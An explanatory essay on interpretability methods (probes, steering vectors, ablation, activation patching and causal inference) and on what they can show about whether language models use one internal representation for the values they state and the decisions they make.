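# What probes and steering can show about shared value representations in language models

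## The claim of a shared value representation and the tools used to test it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Such a model can usually describe its values fluently when asked, and the choices it makes during a task favour some values over others. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, want to know whether the model uses the same internal representation of a value when it describes that value and when it makes those choices.

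Suppose a model reads the questionnaire item "I see myself as someone who is cautious" and answers 5, for strong agreement. In a fresh conversation, the same model is given the Columbia Card Task, which psychologists use to measure risk-taking in people. Thirty-two cards lie face down. The prompt states how many are loss cards, how much each safe card earns and how much a loss card takes away. Turning over a loss card ends the round, and the model must say in advance how many cards it would turn over. If the deck has one loss card and the model answers 24, it has a three-in-four chance of hitting that card, which seems at odds with the caution it reported. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires and tasks of this kind.

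The rating is a stated value: what a model says it values or would do, in a questionnaire or a self-description. The number of cards is an enacted decision: what the model chooses when it faces a task or a dilemma. (Finer divisions are possible, and Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, keep ratings, choices and free written answers apart.) A shared value representation would be one internal variable that the model uses in producing both. Write z for that variable, q for the questionnaire prompt and t for the task prompt. The claim is then that

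stated value = f(z, q) and enacted decision = g(z, t)

with the same z in both. This is a claim about causes. Someone who could reach into the network and change z, leaving everything else alone, should be able to move the rating and the card count together.

Much of the research on values uses the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which include security, conformity and hedonism. Some of the best-controlled experiments instead study risk-taking, truthfulness or whether a model detects that it is being tested. Their lessons about method also apply to values because the inference has the same form. A researcher finds a pattern in the network's internal state, links it to two kinds of output, and must decide whether one variable accounts for both. The effect sizes, however, may not carry over.

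A shared value representation would help developers audit and control models. Developers cannot stage every situation a model will meet, and Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that long tasks involving tools or several parties are expensive to build and hard to measure. A questionnaire costs almost nothing, and if one variable drove both answers and actions, an auditor could learn from the answers how the model would act. For control, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which let practitioners monitor and adjust a character trait inside the network without retraining it. An engineer who had found the variable for caution could increase it once and expect more caution in both the questionnaire and the card game. Both uses assume, as Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) put it in *Representational Control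 over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, that one disposition underlies what the model says and what it does.

Comparisons of models' outputs give some reason to doubt the claim. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models' answers to a 40-item value questionnaire had a mean correlation of 0.32 with the values shown in their choices across 3,000 dilemmas, compared with 0.41 for people. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own behaviour from a description of the situation, and found almost no relation (0.04) between these predictions and what the models did in nine behavioural evaluations.

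### Activations and directions

Correlations between outputs leave the mechanism open, so researchers look inside. Current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that typically runs to several thousand entries, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors that reach it and adds the update on:

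h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + update

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and usually cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) for the term. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector the model computes for a token at a given layer. In the work on values, it is usually the residual stream at that layer. Activations depend on the preceding text as well as the token itself, so the word "risk" has different activations in a personality item and in the rules of a card game.

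A direction is a vector v in this space that researchers propose as the counterpart of a concept such as honesty or risk-taking. The proposal rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions. If v has length one, the dot product h·v, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far the activation h extends along v, and a larger number should mean more of the concept. The hypothesis does not hold for every concept. Some models, for example, encode the days of the week as points around a circle. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about a direction, such as "the honesty direction", is well defined only for a given model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset.

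### Tools for reading activations and for changing them

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a label from activations. They collect activations on texts whose labels they know, for instance passages that uphold security and passages that disregard it. Then they fit a weight vector w and an offset b so that

p = σ(w·h + b)

comes close to 1 on the first group and to 0 on the second. The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a way to study what individual layers contribute. The fitted weights also supply a direction, and *VISPA* (2026) takes w, scaled to length one, as the direction of a value.

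A probe's results depend heavily on the labels it is trained to predict. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers kept the same network but relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

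A difference-of-means vector needs no classifier. It is the mean activation on examples with a trait minus the mean on examples without it:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Alexander Turner and colleagues worked from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate". Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of differences that are incidental to any one pair, and *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) made this a common method. But the average keeps any consistent difference between the two sets of prompts, which may include tone, length or vocabulary as well as the intended trait.

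Steering uses a direction to change the model's output. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations:

h becomes h + a·v

The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the opposite way. The model's weights don't change. Steering often works on average, but its effect varies from case to case. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that on some inputs the effect is negligible or opposite to the intended one, and that high strengths can degrade the text. Unintended changes from steering are called off-target effects. Because adding almost any large vector disturbs a network somewhat, careful studies also include a random-direction control, which means steering with a random vector of matched size to test whether the chosen direction has a greater effect. *What Does Activation Steering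 Control?* (2026) uses this control.

Ablation takes a direction out. For a v of length one,

h becomes h − (h·v)v

which leaves the activation with no component along v and otherwise intact. In a toy space of two dimensions, take h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0). Steering with a = 2 gives (5, 4), while ablation gives (0, 4). If the output depends on the first coordinate, both operations should alter it. The word also has a broader use, for setting whole activations to zero, which discards everything they carried.

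Activation patching is more targeted, because it swaps in an activation that the model has itself produced. The researcher runs the model on a donor prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a recipient prompt while overwriting one activation, at a chosen layer and token, with the donor's:

h (recipient) becomes h (donor)

Comparing the patched run with the ordinary recipient run shows what the swap did. The choice of donor and recipient prompts determines what the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" as the recipient, which the model completes with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in" as the donor. If patching makes the model more likely to answer "Paris", the patched activation carries information about the landmark. Using an Italian sentence about the Colosseum as the donor would instead show where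 the model stores the language of the prompt.

The direction of the swap also determines what it tests. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If the output needs two components, restoring only one doesn't bring the behaviour back, but damaging either one breaks it.

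A direction that reads a concept well will not necessarily change it well. Lee and colleagues list two separate hypotheses, that a linear probe can measure a concept and that adding a vector can modify it. A mathematical result connects the two, but only for the last layer, just before the model picks a token. Most steering takes place in the middle of the network, where the connection has to be tested by experiment.

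### Four accounts of saying and doing

The model described earlier rates itself cautious but turns 24 cards. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues name three explanations that fit such a mismatch equally well when one sees only prompts and answers.

On the separate-representations account, the model computes its rating from one variable, z₁, and its card count from another, z₂, rather than both from a shared z. The first might reflect what the model learned in training about how a careful assistant talks, and the second might be an estimate of expected winnings. Changing z₁ would then change how the model describes itself without changing how it plays.

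In the different-readout account, statements and decisions depend on the same variable, but different pathways turn it into an answer. In the notation above, z is the same and f and g differ. For example, a moderate level of caution could produce a rating of 5 on a scale where high scores are flattering, and a choice of 24 cards in a game where the payoffs strongly affect the choice. A model of this kind has a shared value representation, so a weak correlation between statements and decisions does not by itself refute the claim.

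According to the elicitation account, the mismatch comes from the way researchers ask. A questionnaire item and a task prompt may never put the model into comparable states, or the answers may reflect the format more than any value. The evidence that format matters is strong. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory and treated each answer as

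answer = m + k(θ − m) + r + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, and r is the response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content. The factor k is +1 for an item such as "I worry about things" and −1 for its reverse, "I keep my cool". The trait therefore moves the answers to these two items in opposite directions, while response bias moves both in the same direction. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% of the variation between people.

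Results also depend on which answers the model is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the ranking implied by their choices in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the abstract comparisons. When the dilemmas offered those options as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. To study such sensitivity, experimenters vary the framing, which is the wording placed around a fixed task text, for example to announce a test or assign a role. They also vary the persona, which is the character the model plays, either its default assistant or one set up by a prompt.

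The way a model is questioned can create agreement between its answers as easily as disagreement. If the questionnaire and the card game are in the same conversation, the model's earlier rating is still in its prompt when it chooses, and can influence the choice. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues call this within-session context priming and distinguish it from common-cause coupling, in which a stable state of the model shapes both answers.

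A fourth possibility, the correlated-variables account, is that the model has one variable for cautious talk and another for cautious action, and the two merely go together in the data. This would be unsurprising in a network trained on human writing, where characters who call themselves careful mostly behave carefully. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the general problem with refusal. An activation may accurately predict whether a model will refuse because some other concept, encoded in an earlier layer, affects both the activation and the refusal. They add that if two concepts, such as sentiment and topic, always change together in the examples, a method that learns from those changes will not recover them separately. Distinguishing cautious talk from cautious action therefore requires cases where one varies without the other, such as a character who boasts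 of daring but turns over only two cards.

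## Why the same probe and steering results fit several mechanisms

Whether an experiment can separate these accounts depends on the kind of causal question it answers. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted such questions into a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from a lower rung does not by itself settle a question on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability, using refusal as their example.

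### Pearl's three rungs

Association involves only observation. A researcher collects prompts, notes whether the model refused or complied (call the outcome y), and asks whether the activations h help to predict it:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

A successful probe shows that an outside classifier can decode refusal from the probed layer. That layer may still have no part in computing refusal, and later layers may never use the decoded information. A probe that predicts card counts from activations recorded during a questionnaire would likewise show only that the counts can be decoded from those activations.

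In an intervention, the researcher sets the activation to a chosen value h′ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Pearl writes this as do(h := h′) to distinguish it from observing h′. The researcher then compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with the ordinary rate p(y). Steering, ablation and activation patching are all interventions. If refusals become more frequent, the researcher can conclude that this edit changes refusal on the prompts tested. But the model may have other mechanisms that produce refusals, and the edit may fail against a new jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into complying.

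A counterfactual question concerns one particular run. For example, a model has complied with a harmful request, and the researcher asks what change to its activations would have made it refuse. Pearl's method has three steps: infer from the observed run everything else that shaped it, make the change, and compute the outcome with everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues hold that patching carries out only the second step. That seems a little strict for a neural network, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with the same weights and random seed, which nobody can do with a patient in a drug trial. The harder problem is that researchers must establish which change to the activations reduces caution and nothing else before they can ask what the model would have done had it been less cautious.

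Joshi and colleagues include steering among their case studies. An experimenter who steers a model towards honesty shows that the output distribution p(y | do(h := h + a·v)) varies with the steering strength a, which is enough to establish what they call a control handle. It isn't enough to establish that the model has an honesty variable, an internal quantity through which it computes its answers, although researchers usually claim this too. The vector might mix several concepts, be one of many that work equally well, or exploit a shortcut that plays no part in the model's ordinary computation. Better evidence would include transfer to new kinds of prompt, effects confined to a small subspace, and a causal model of the computation that correctly predicts how the edit combines with others.

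This sort of overstatement seems to be common. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used language models, with some human checking, to compare the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as saying more than their evidence supported. The count is imprecise because it depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

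Even the right kind of evidence may fit more than one explanation. Hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish form an equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings that look alike and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. Bringing a magnet near them reveals the difference. A shared variable and a pair of correlated variables can be just as hard to tell apart, as a network small enough to work through by hand shows.

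### A network with two coordinates

Let the activation have two coordinates, h = (s, b), each equal to +1 (cautious) or −1 (daring). The sign of s alone determines the stated answer, and the sign of b alone determines the decision. The two coordinates agree in 90% of prompts:

| s | b | Share of prompts | Stated answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | cautious | cautious |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | daring | daring |
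| +1 | −1 | 5% | cautious | daring |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | daring | cautious |

A probe for the stated answer only has to read s, because s determines the label. When the same probe is applied to decisions without retraining, it is right whenever b equals s, which is 90% of the time. A researcher who did not know that decisions depend on b rather than s could easily report that a probe for stated caution generalises to behaviour.

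The difference of means gives a similar impression. In prompts with a cautious stated answer, s is always +1, while b is +1 nine times in ten and so averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Prompts with a daring stated answer are the mirror image. Hence

v = (1, 0.8) − (−1, −0.8) = (2, 1.6)

The labels concerned only what the model stated, yet the vector has a large component along b. (The probe has none, so the two methods can yield different directions from the same data.) Take a prompt on which the model is daring in both respects, and steer with a = 1:

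(−1, −1) + (2, 1.6) = (1, 0.6)

Both coordinates are now positive, so the statement and the decision both become cautious. Subtracting v from (1, 1) makes both daring again. The network has no shared variable, but these are the results we would expect if it had one.

The standard controls do not reveal the mistake. The vector v has a length of about 2.56. If s and b were two coordinates among 4,096, a typical size for a real model, a random vector of that length would usually change each by about 2.56/64 = 0.04, far less than the change of 1 needed to flip an answer, so v would easily pass a random-direction control. Ablation is also misleading, because removing the component along v from (1, 1) leaves roughly (−0.10, 0.12), and both outputs lose most of the signal they depend on. Varying the strength a gives at best a hint that the variables are separate. The statement flips once a exceeds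 0.5 and the decision once a exceeds 0.625, so for a narrow range of strengths only the statement changes. But a network with one shared variable and a slightly higher threshold for decisions would show the same gap.

To find out which variables drive which outputs, the experimenter has to change only s. If the experimenter starts from (−1, −1) and replaces s with the +1 from another prompt, the activation becomes (1, −1). The model now describes itself as cautious but still makes the daring choice. If one variable had driven both outputs, the decision would have changed too. Activation patching attempts such swaps in real networks, where the coordinates are unlabeled.

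The component of v along b comes entirely from the choice of prompts. If s and b agree in a fraction p of them, the difference of means is

v = (2, 4p − 2)

With p = 0.5 this gives (2, 0), and steering changes only the statement. With p = 0.1 it gives (2, −1.6), and steering towards cautious talk makes the decisions less cautious, even though the network is identical in every case.

In the toy network, the average m = (s + b)/2 is shared in the sense that raising it pushes both outputs the same way. The geometry also gives no reason to prefer the axes s and b to m and (s − b)/2. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that finding a subspace does not settle which axes within it carry meaning. But m cannot be the z of the shared-representation claim, because z has to account for both outputs once the prompts are given. In one prompt out of ten, m is zero and the model still gives two definite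 and opposite answers.

### Why a null result is ambiguous too

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed steering experiment that no shared variable exists. Suppose that a single variable z, for caution, does feed both the questionnaire and the card game:

rating = 4 + 2z, with a maximum of 5

cards turned over = 32 − 8z

At z = 1 the model rates itself 5 and turns over 24 cards, like the model described earlier. Raising z to 2 reduces the number of cards to 16, but the rating stays at 5, the top of the scale. The experimenter sees behaviour change without any change in self-description, as the separate-representations account predicts. Lowering z reveals the link only below 0.5, where the rating begins to drop.

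This kind of limit, which engineers call saturation, can have causes other than the printed scale. Training may have fixed the model's self-description so firmly that moderate changes in z don't affect it. Or the payoffs in the game may be so lopsided that the model would make the same choice at any plausible level of caution, in which case the decision is the output that doesn't change.

Steering may also fail because of the vector. Braun measured how closely the activation differences from individual training pairs align with the steering vector built from them. This alignment correlated with every measure of steering success in the study. When it is low, the differences point in different directions, and adding one constant vector poorly approximates whatever the network does.

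More careful averaging may not solve the problem. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), a study of steering with a single vector, attributes 42% of the variance in direction to concepts taking different forms in different contexts. Reweighting the prompts barely changed the result: the new vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the old one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If a concept occupies several dimensions, a single vector can capture only part of it. Caution could be such a concept. A vector from questionnaire items might then miss the dimensions that matter most in a card game, even though both tasks draw on one subspace. (How loosely connected those dimensions can be before "one representation" becomes the wrong description is partly a matter of definition.)

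A concept can also be present in a form that a difference of means cannot use. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores each concept on whether the activations contain it in any form, including a nonlinear one, and on whether it lines up linearly with the model's output. Across 24 families of two-way concepts, higher linear scores went with stronger steering. Steering did not work on concepts that were present but not lined up with the output. Linear scores from Google's Gemma also correlated with steering strength in one of Alibaba's Qwen models (0.85) and in Meta's Llama 8B (0.88). So steering failures seem to depend partly on the concept, and they may recur in other models.

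A null steering result counts against a shared variable only if the steering vector moves the output it was derived from. The other output also needs room to move in the direction of the push, and some other intervention, perhaps a plain instruction in the prompt, should be able to move it. Without these checks, an unchanged decision may mean only that the vector was poor or the task was insensitive.

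### Are steering vectors unique?

Talk of "the caution direction" also presupposes that there is only one. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. Their main proof concerns the logits, the scores o that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. For a small push, the effect of steering is approximately linear:

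o(h + a·v) ≈ o(h) + a·Jv

Here J is the Jacobian, a table giving the rate at which each logit changes as each coordinate of the activation changes. The null space of J is the set of vectors n for which Jn = 0, so that a small push along n leaves every logit where it was. For any such n,

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

To this approximation, steering with v + n therefore has the same effect as steering with v. The same is true of v plus any multiple of n, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent. For example, suppose an activation has three coordinates and the output depends only on the first two. Steering with (1, 2, 0) then has the same effect as steering with (1, 2, 7), and nobody can tell from the output which vector a researcher used.

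Venkatesh and Kurapath also argue from the fact that one can rewrite a network's weights to change its internal coordinates without changing its behaviour. This shows that the rewritten network would need a different steering vector. It does not show that one fixed model has two equivalent vectors, which is the concern for a researcher steering that model.

The algebra of the main proof is correct, but it gives a different vector equivalent to v only if the null space contains a nonzero vector. This isn't guaranteed, because a model may have 50,000 logits and only 4,000 coordinates, so every direction could affect some logit at least slightly. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect the effective rank of J, the number of directions with an appreciable effect, to be far below 4,000. But ignoring small effects makes the equivalence only approximate. J also varies between prompts, so a vector equivalent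 to v on every prompt must differ from v by a vector that lies in the null space of J for all of them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the size of this space does not resolve the doubt. They examined how activations vary over 200 prompts and found an effective rank of 57 to 63 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, and 116 to 139 for Qwen2.5 3B, which has 2,048. They report that the null space makes up about 94% of activation space for Llama and 86 to 88% for Qwen, but their own formula, (d − rank)/d, gives over 98% and about 93 to 94%. A larger problem is that they measured how much activations vary, which does not show how sensitive outputs are to them. Pushing activations along a direction could change the output drastically even if they hardly ever vary along it. The sample also limits the estimate, because if each prompt supplies one activation, 200 prompts cannot show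 variation along more than 199 directions. They acknowledge that they have not verified that the space they estimated is the null space in the proof.

Steering also tends to use large vectors, for which the linear approximation may fail. Transformers rescale activations before most of their computations, so adding a large vector can shrink the relative size of everything else, even if a tiny vector in the same direction would have had no effect.

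The experiments test a looser kind of equivalence. Venkatesh and Kurapath took a random vector, removed its component along v, and added the rest to v. They then steered the two models with v and with the altered vector, and scored the resulting text for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the spread of the scores. Most differences were small, including those on new topics and genres. But for truthfulness and agreeableness, d was about 0.7 on prompts like those used to build the vectors (by convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large). They suggest this is because classifiers score these traits less reliably, but the evidence for equivalence is still weakest for the two traits closest to values.

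Adding a random vector to v is a weak test in a space this large. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a component of only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. Even if formality depended only on the direction of v, the altered vector would still contain all of v, so the text would be about as formal as before and the two vectors would appear equivalent. A more demanding test would look for a vector at right angles to v that produces the trait by itself.

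On Qwen, the random orthogonal vectors moved the logits by 40.9, nearly as far as v did (43.7), whereas a vector in the null space would barely have moved them. Venkatesh and Kurapath liken v to a steady wind and the random part to turbulence, which has comparable energy but no consistent direction. They may well be right, but in that case the trait scores agree because the disturbances average out, not because of the null-space theorem.

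It would also help to know how much v changes behaviour compared with no steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shift behaviour as intended, but their tables include no comparison with unsteered text. If v had only a slight effect on some trait, v and its altered version would score alike because neither changed the text much.

They also report equivalent behaviour for vectors extracted by the difference of means and by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most. If two vectors at a wide angle to each other had the same effect, that would be better evidence of non-uniqueness than a random addition. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since v and −v are equally good solutions, so the angle can make two methods appear to disagree when they have found the same line.

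Even if steering vectors are never unique, a direction can still have a causal role. In the two-coordinate network, the stated answer depends only on s, so a steering vector's effect on that answer depends only on how far the vector extends along s. The vectors (2, 1.6) and (2, −2.5) therefore have the same effect, even though they are at right angles (2 × 2 − 1.6 × 2.5 = 0).

The same two vectors have opposite effects on decisions, since one raises b by 1.6 and the other lowers it by 2.5. Vectors can therefore have the same effect on one output but different effects on another, so a study that measures both statements and decisions can rule out some vectors that a study of statements alone could not. Venkatesh and Kurapath list conditions that would make a steering vector recoverable, including sparsity (the true vector has few nonzero entries) and data from several environments in which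 the incidental correlations differ. In the toy network, varying p would provide such environments, because the component along s stays at 2 while the component along b changes with the prompts.

### Whether a method that works needs a unique explanation

An engineer may reasonably reply that the mechanism doesn't matter if the vector works as intended. Joshi and colleagues discuss a developed form of this view, which they attribute to Neel Nanda and colleagues. In this pragmatic approach, researchers choose proxy tasks on which success would advance a larger goal, and judge a method by the model's behaviour on those tasks. The approach has had successes without a proof that the underlying variables are unique. Steering vectors can induce refusal, and grandmasters have improved their play with concepts extracted from a chess program.

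Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is evidence about the larger goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that revert when someone paraphrases the question, and probes and steering vectors that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. They also accept that the precision needed depends on the task. A steering vector may only have to act within the right subspace, while changing one item of knowledge requires isolating that item.

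The pragmatic reply holds when the people who rely on a method can check the outcome they care about under conditions close to actual use. In the two-coordinate network, a developer who wants cautious statements and cautious choices on familiar prompts can steer with (2, 1.6), which moves both outputs. The developer can measure both, so for this purpose they don't need to know whether one or two variables underlie them.

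An auditor cannot make that check when using stated values to forecast decisions in situations nobody has tested. Suppose further training makes the toy model talk more cautiously by setting s to +1 on every prompt but leaves b unchanged. The probe for stated caution now returns "cautious" every time, and its accuracy in predicting decisions falls from 90% to 50%. If a single variable had driven both statements and decisions, the training would have made the decisions cautious too.

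## Probe studies: what can be read from activations and whether the model uses it

Probe experiments on real models look more encouraging than the toy network would suggest. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes only on abstract descriptions of values, then found that the same probes detected those values in stories and in reasoning about decisions. We would expect this transfer if a model used the same representation to talk about values and to act on them.

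### Ten values in six models

The study covers ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. The six open-weight models come from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families and have between 3 and 9 billion parameters. For each value, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 400 related sentences and 400 unrelated ones, and the model under study explained each sentence in up to 80 words. GPT-4o then scored every word of these explanations from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value. In one explanation of patriotism, "patriotism" scored 6, "nation" 4 and "loyalty" 3.

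The probe learned to predict these scores, word by word:

predicted relevance = max(0, w·x + b)

Here x is the output of a layer's feed-forward block, which is one part of the update the layer adds to the residual stream. For each value, Zhang and colleagues kept the probe from the layer where predictions best matched GPT-4o's scores on held-out explanations. In most of the models, this was a middle layer.

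They then applied the probes to three kinds of text and averaged the scores over all the words. The first was the held-out explanations. The second was descriptions of events, written by GPT-4o or taken from Wikipedia, Quora and CNN. One example suggests curiosity without naming it: children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. The third was the model's own analysis of a story.

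In all 180 combinations of ten values, three kinds of text and six models, the matching probe scored higher than the nine others. The margins were moderate, with the next-highest probe scoring 20 to 32% lower on average, depending on the model and the kind of text. The gap was smaller for explanations of equality in Qwen3 8B, where the equality probe averaged 0.34 and the cooperation probe 0.32. Zhang and colleagues report average scores, with the mismatched probes as the baseline, so their figures do not show how often a probe would classify a single text correctly.

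Zhang and colleagues also used the probes' weights to steer the models. They asked the models whether a text was related to a given value, or which of two actions they would take in a story. Steering toward a value made the models more likely to call an event related to it and to choose the action that expressed it. Steering away from the value had the opposite effect. Judgments about the abstract explanations did not change. They suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors, or may lie in a region of activation space where moderate steering has no visible effect.

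A simpler explanation is saturation, as with the rating scale that stops at 5. Half of the abstract texts were plainly about the value and half plainly were not, and for most of them the models already gave "yes" a probability near 100% or 0% without steering. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds of "yes" raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 99% only to 99.6%. For events and decisions, Zhang and colleagues left out the texts for which the unsteered model strongly favored one answer. They kept such texts in the abstract test, so the difference between the tests may come from this selection.

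The positive steering results need a further check. In the template for the decision stories, option A is always the action that expresses the value, and in the tests on events, "Yes" is always the answer that counts as an effect. A vector that only made the model more likely to answer "A" or "Yes" would give similar results. Steering with a random vector, or asking about courage while steering along the curiosity direction, would help rule this out, but the main experiments include neither.

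### What transfer shows when the vocabulary recurs

GPT-4o had instructions to name the value in every relevant sentence and to avoid any hint of it in the others. A probe could therefore do well on the training texts by recognising the name and the words that usually accompany it. The diary story does not contain the word "curiosity", so recognising the name would not be enough there. But it does contain "discovered" and "deciphering", which often occur near "curiosity" in ordinary English, and a probe that had learned such associations would respond to them. Some event texts do contain the value's name. One describes a scientist whose work rests on ego and not "courage", and another describes a power grid that is not "at rest".

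The overlap is probably greatest in the reasoning about decisions. Zhang and colleagues obtained this reasoning by giving the model a story and telling it to analyse the content only from the perspective of human values. Its replies are likely to name values outright, much as the training texts did.

What a text is about also differs from what a model values. A story about courage should activate a representation of courage in any model that understands it, including one that never chooses the courageous option. The BACH-V probes read the topic of the text, but the shared variable z was supposed to be a disposition of the model. Likewise, a model's answer to whether a text relates to patriotism doesn't measure how much the model values patriotism. The transfer is good evidence that definitions and stories share a representation of the topic, but much weaker evidence that a model uses this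 representation when it decides.

In 2019, when researchers mostly used probes to study grammar, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising individual words. They gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. The network doesn't represent these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. Flexible probes with extra layers tended to have low selectivity because they could memorise the arbitrary labels.

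Shuffling labels among whole texts is a weaker control than assigning arbitrary labels to words. Word labels extend to new texts because the words recur, but shuffled text labels follow no rule that extends to new texts, so nearly every probe falls to about chance on held-out data. In a study like BACH-V, researchers could assign random relevance scores to words and test how well a probe recovers them from unseen explanations. If it did almost as well as with the real scores, the original result might be due largely to word identity.

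Holding out entire topics tests whether a probe works beyond the topics it was trained on. If a curiosity probe was trained only on texts about scientists and schoolchildren, researchers can test it on texts about cooks and accountants. They can also use texts that mention curiosity without showing it, and texts that show it in unfamiliar vocabulary, to separate the word from the value. In the two-coordinate network, prompts where s and b differ serve the same purpose.

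A text-encoder baseline goes further. The researcher passes the same texts through a separate, usually much smaller model that turns sentences into vectors, and trains the same kind of classifier on those vectors. If this classifier predicts the labels as well as the probe does, information that another model can extract from the text is enough to explain the probe's success. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check to validate their probes. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the event texts, and the ratings correlated with the probe scores at about 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the value and the probed model. These correlations support the probes, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, but the three raters saw only the text, so their agreement with the probes also suggests that the probes measure something about the text.

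Even a probe that passed all these controls would not show whether the model uses the information. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested this with a method they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear classifier for a property, removed the classifier's direction from the activations, and repeated both steps until no linear classifier could recover the property. Then they checked whether this changed the model's word predictions more than removing the same number of random directions did. They found that how easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the predictions depended on it.

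Applying the method to the card game would mean removing everything that linearly predicts the caution rating and then counting the cards. The result would be inconclusive either way. If the count stayed the same, the model might have a nonlinear copy of the information or recompute it in a later layer. If the count changed, the removal might also have taken out a correlated variable, as ablation did in the two-coordinate network.

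### Probes before and after the answer

The point at which a researcher records an activation matters as much as what the probe was trained on. Chetvergov and colleagues tested this on 5,144 situations from four collections of dilemmas, using 35 configurations, each a model with a fixed prompt format and settings. The models rated proposed responses one at a time, chose between two responses presented in both orders, and wrote free answers. They also chose between their own earlier free answer and a response from the collection.

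The researchers saved activations at the last token of the prompt and over the tokens of the answer, compressed each to 256 numbers, and trained linear probes on them. These are the median test scores for instruction-tuned models:

| What the probe predicts | Measure | End of prompt | During the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of a response | rank correlation | 0.813 | 0.874 |
| Choice between two responses | balanced accuracy | 0.725 | 0.772 |
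| Choice between own answer and an alternative | balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.635 |
| Values in a free answer | rank correlation | 0.248 | 0.314 |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two possible choices, so guessing gives 0.5. All four scores rise once the answer is under way.

The rise is no surprise, because a language model feeds each token it writes back in as input. The order of events is

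prompt → activation at the end of the prompt → answer → activation at the answer

If a model picked A or B at random, no probe at the end of the prompt could beat chance, but a probe on the token "A" or "B" could be perfect, since it would only have to recognise the letter. Changing the activation at that token could not alter the letter, because the model would already have written it. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore describe the higher scores as evidence that the answer is decodable, and claim no causal mechanism.

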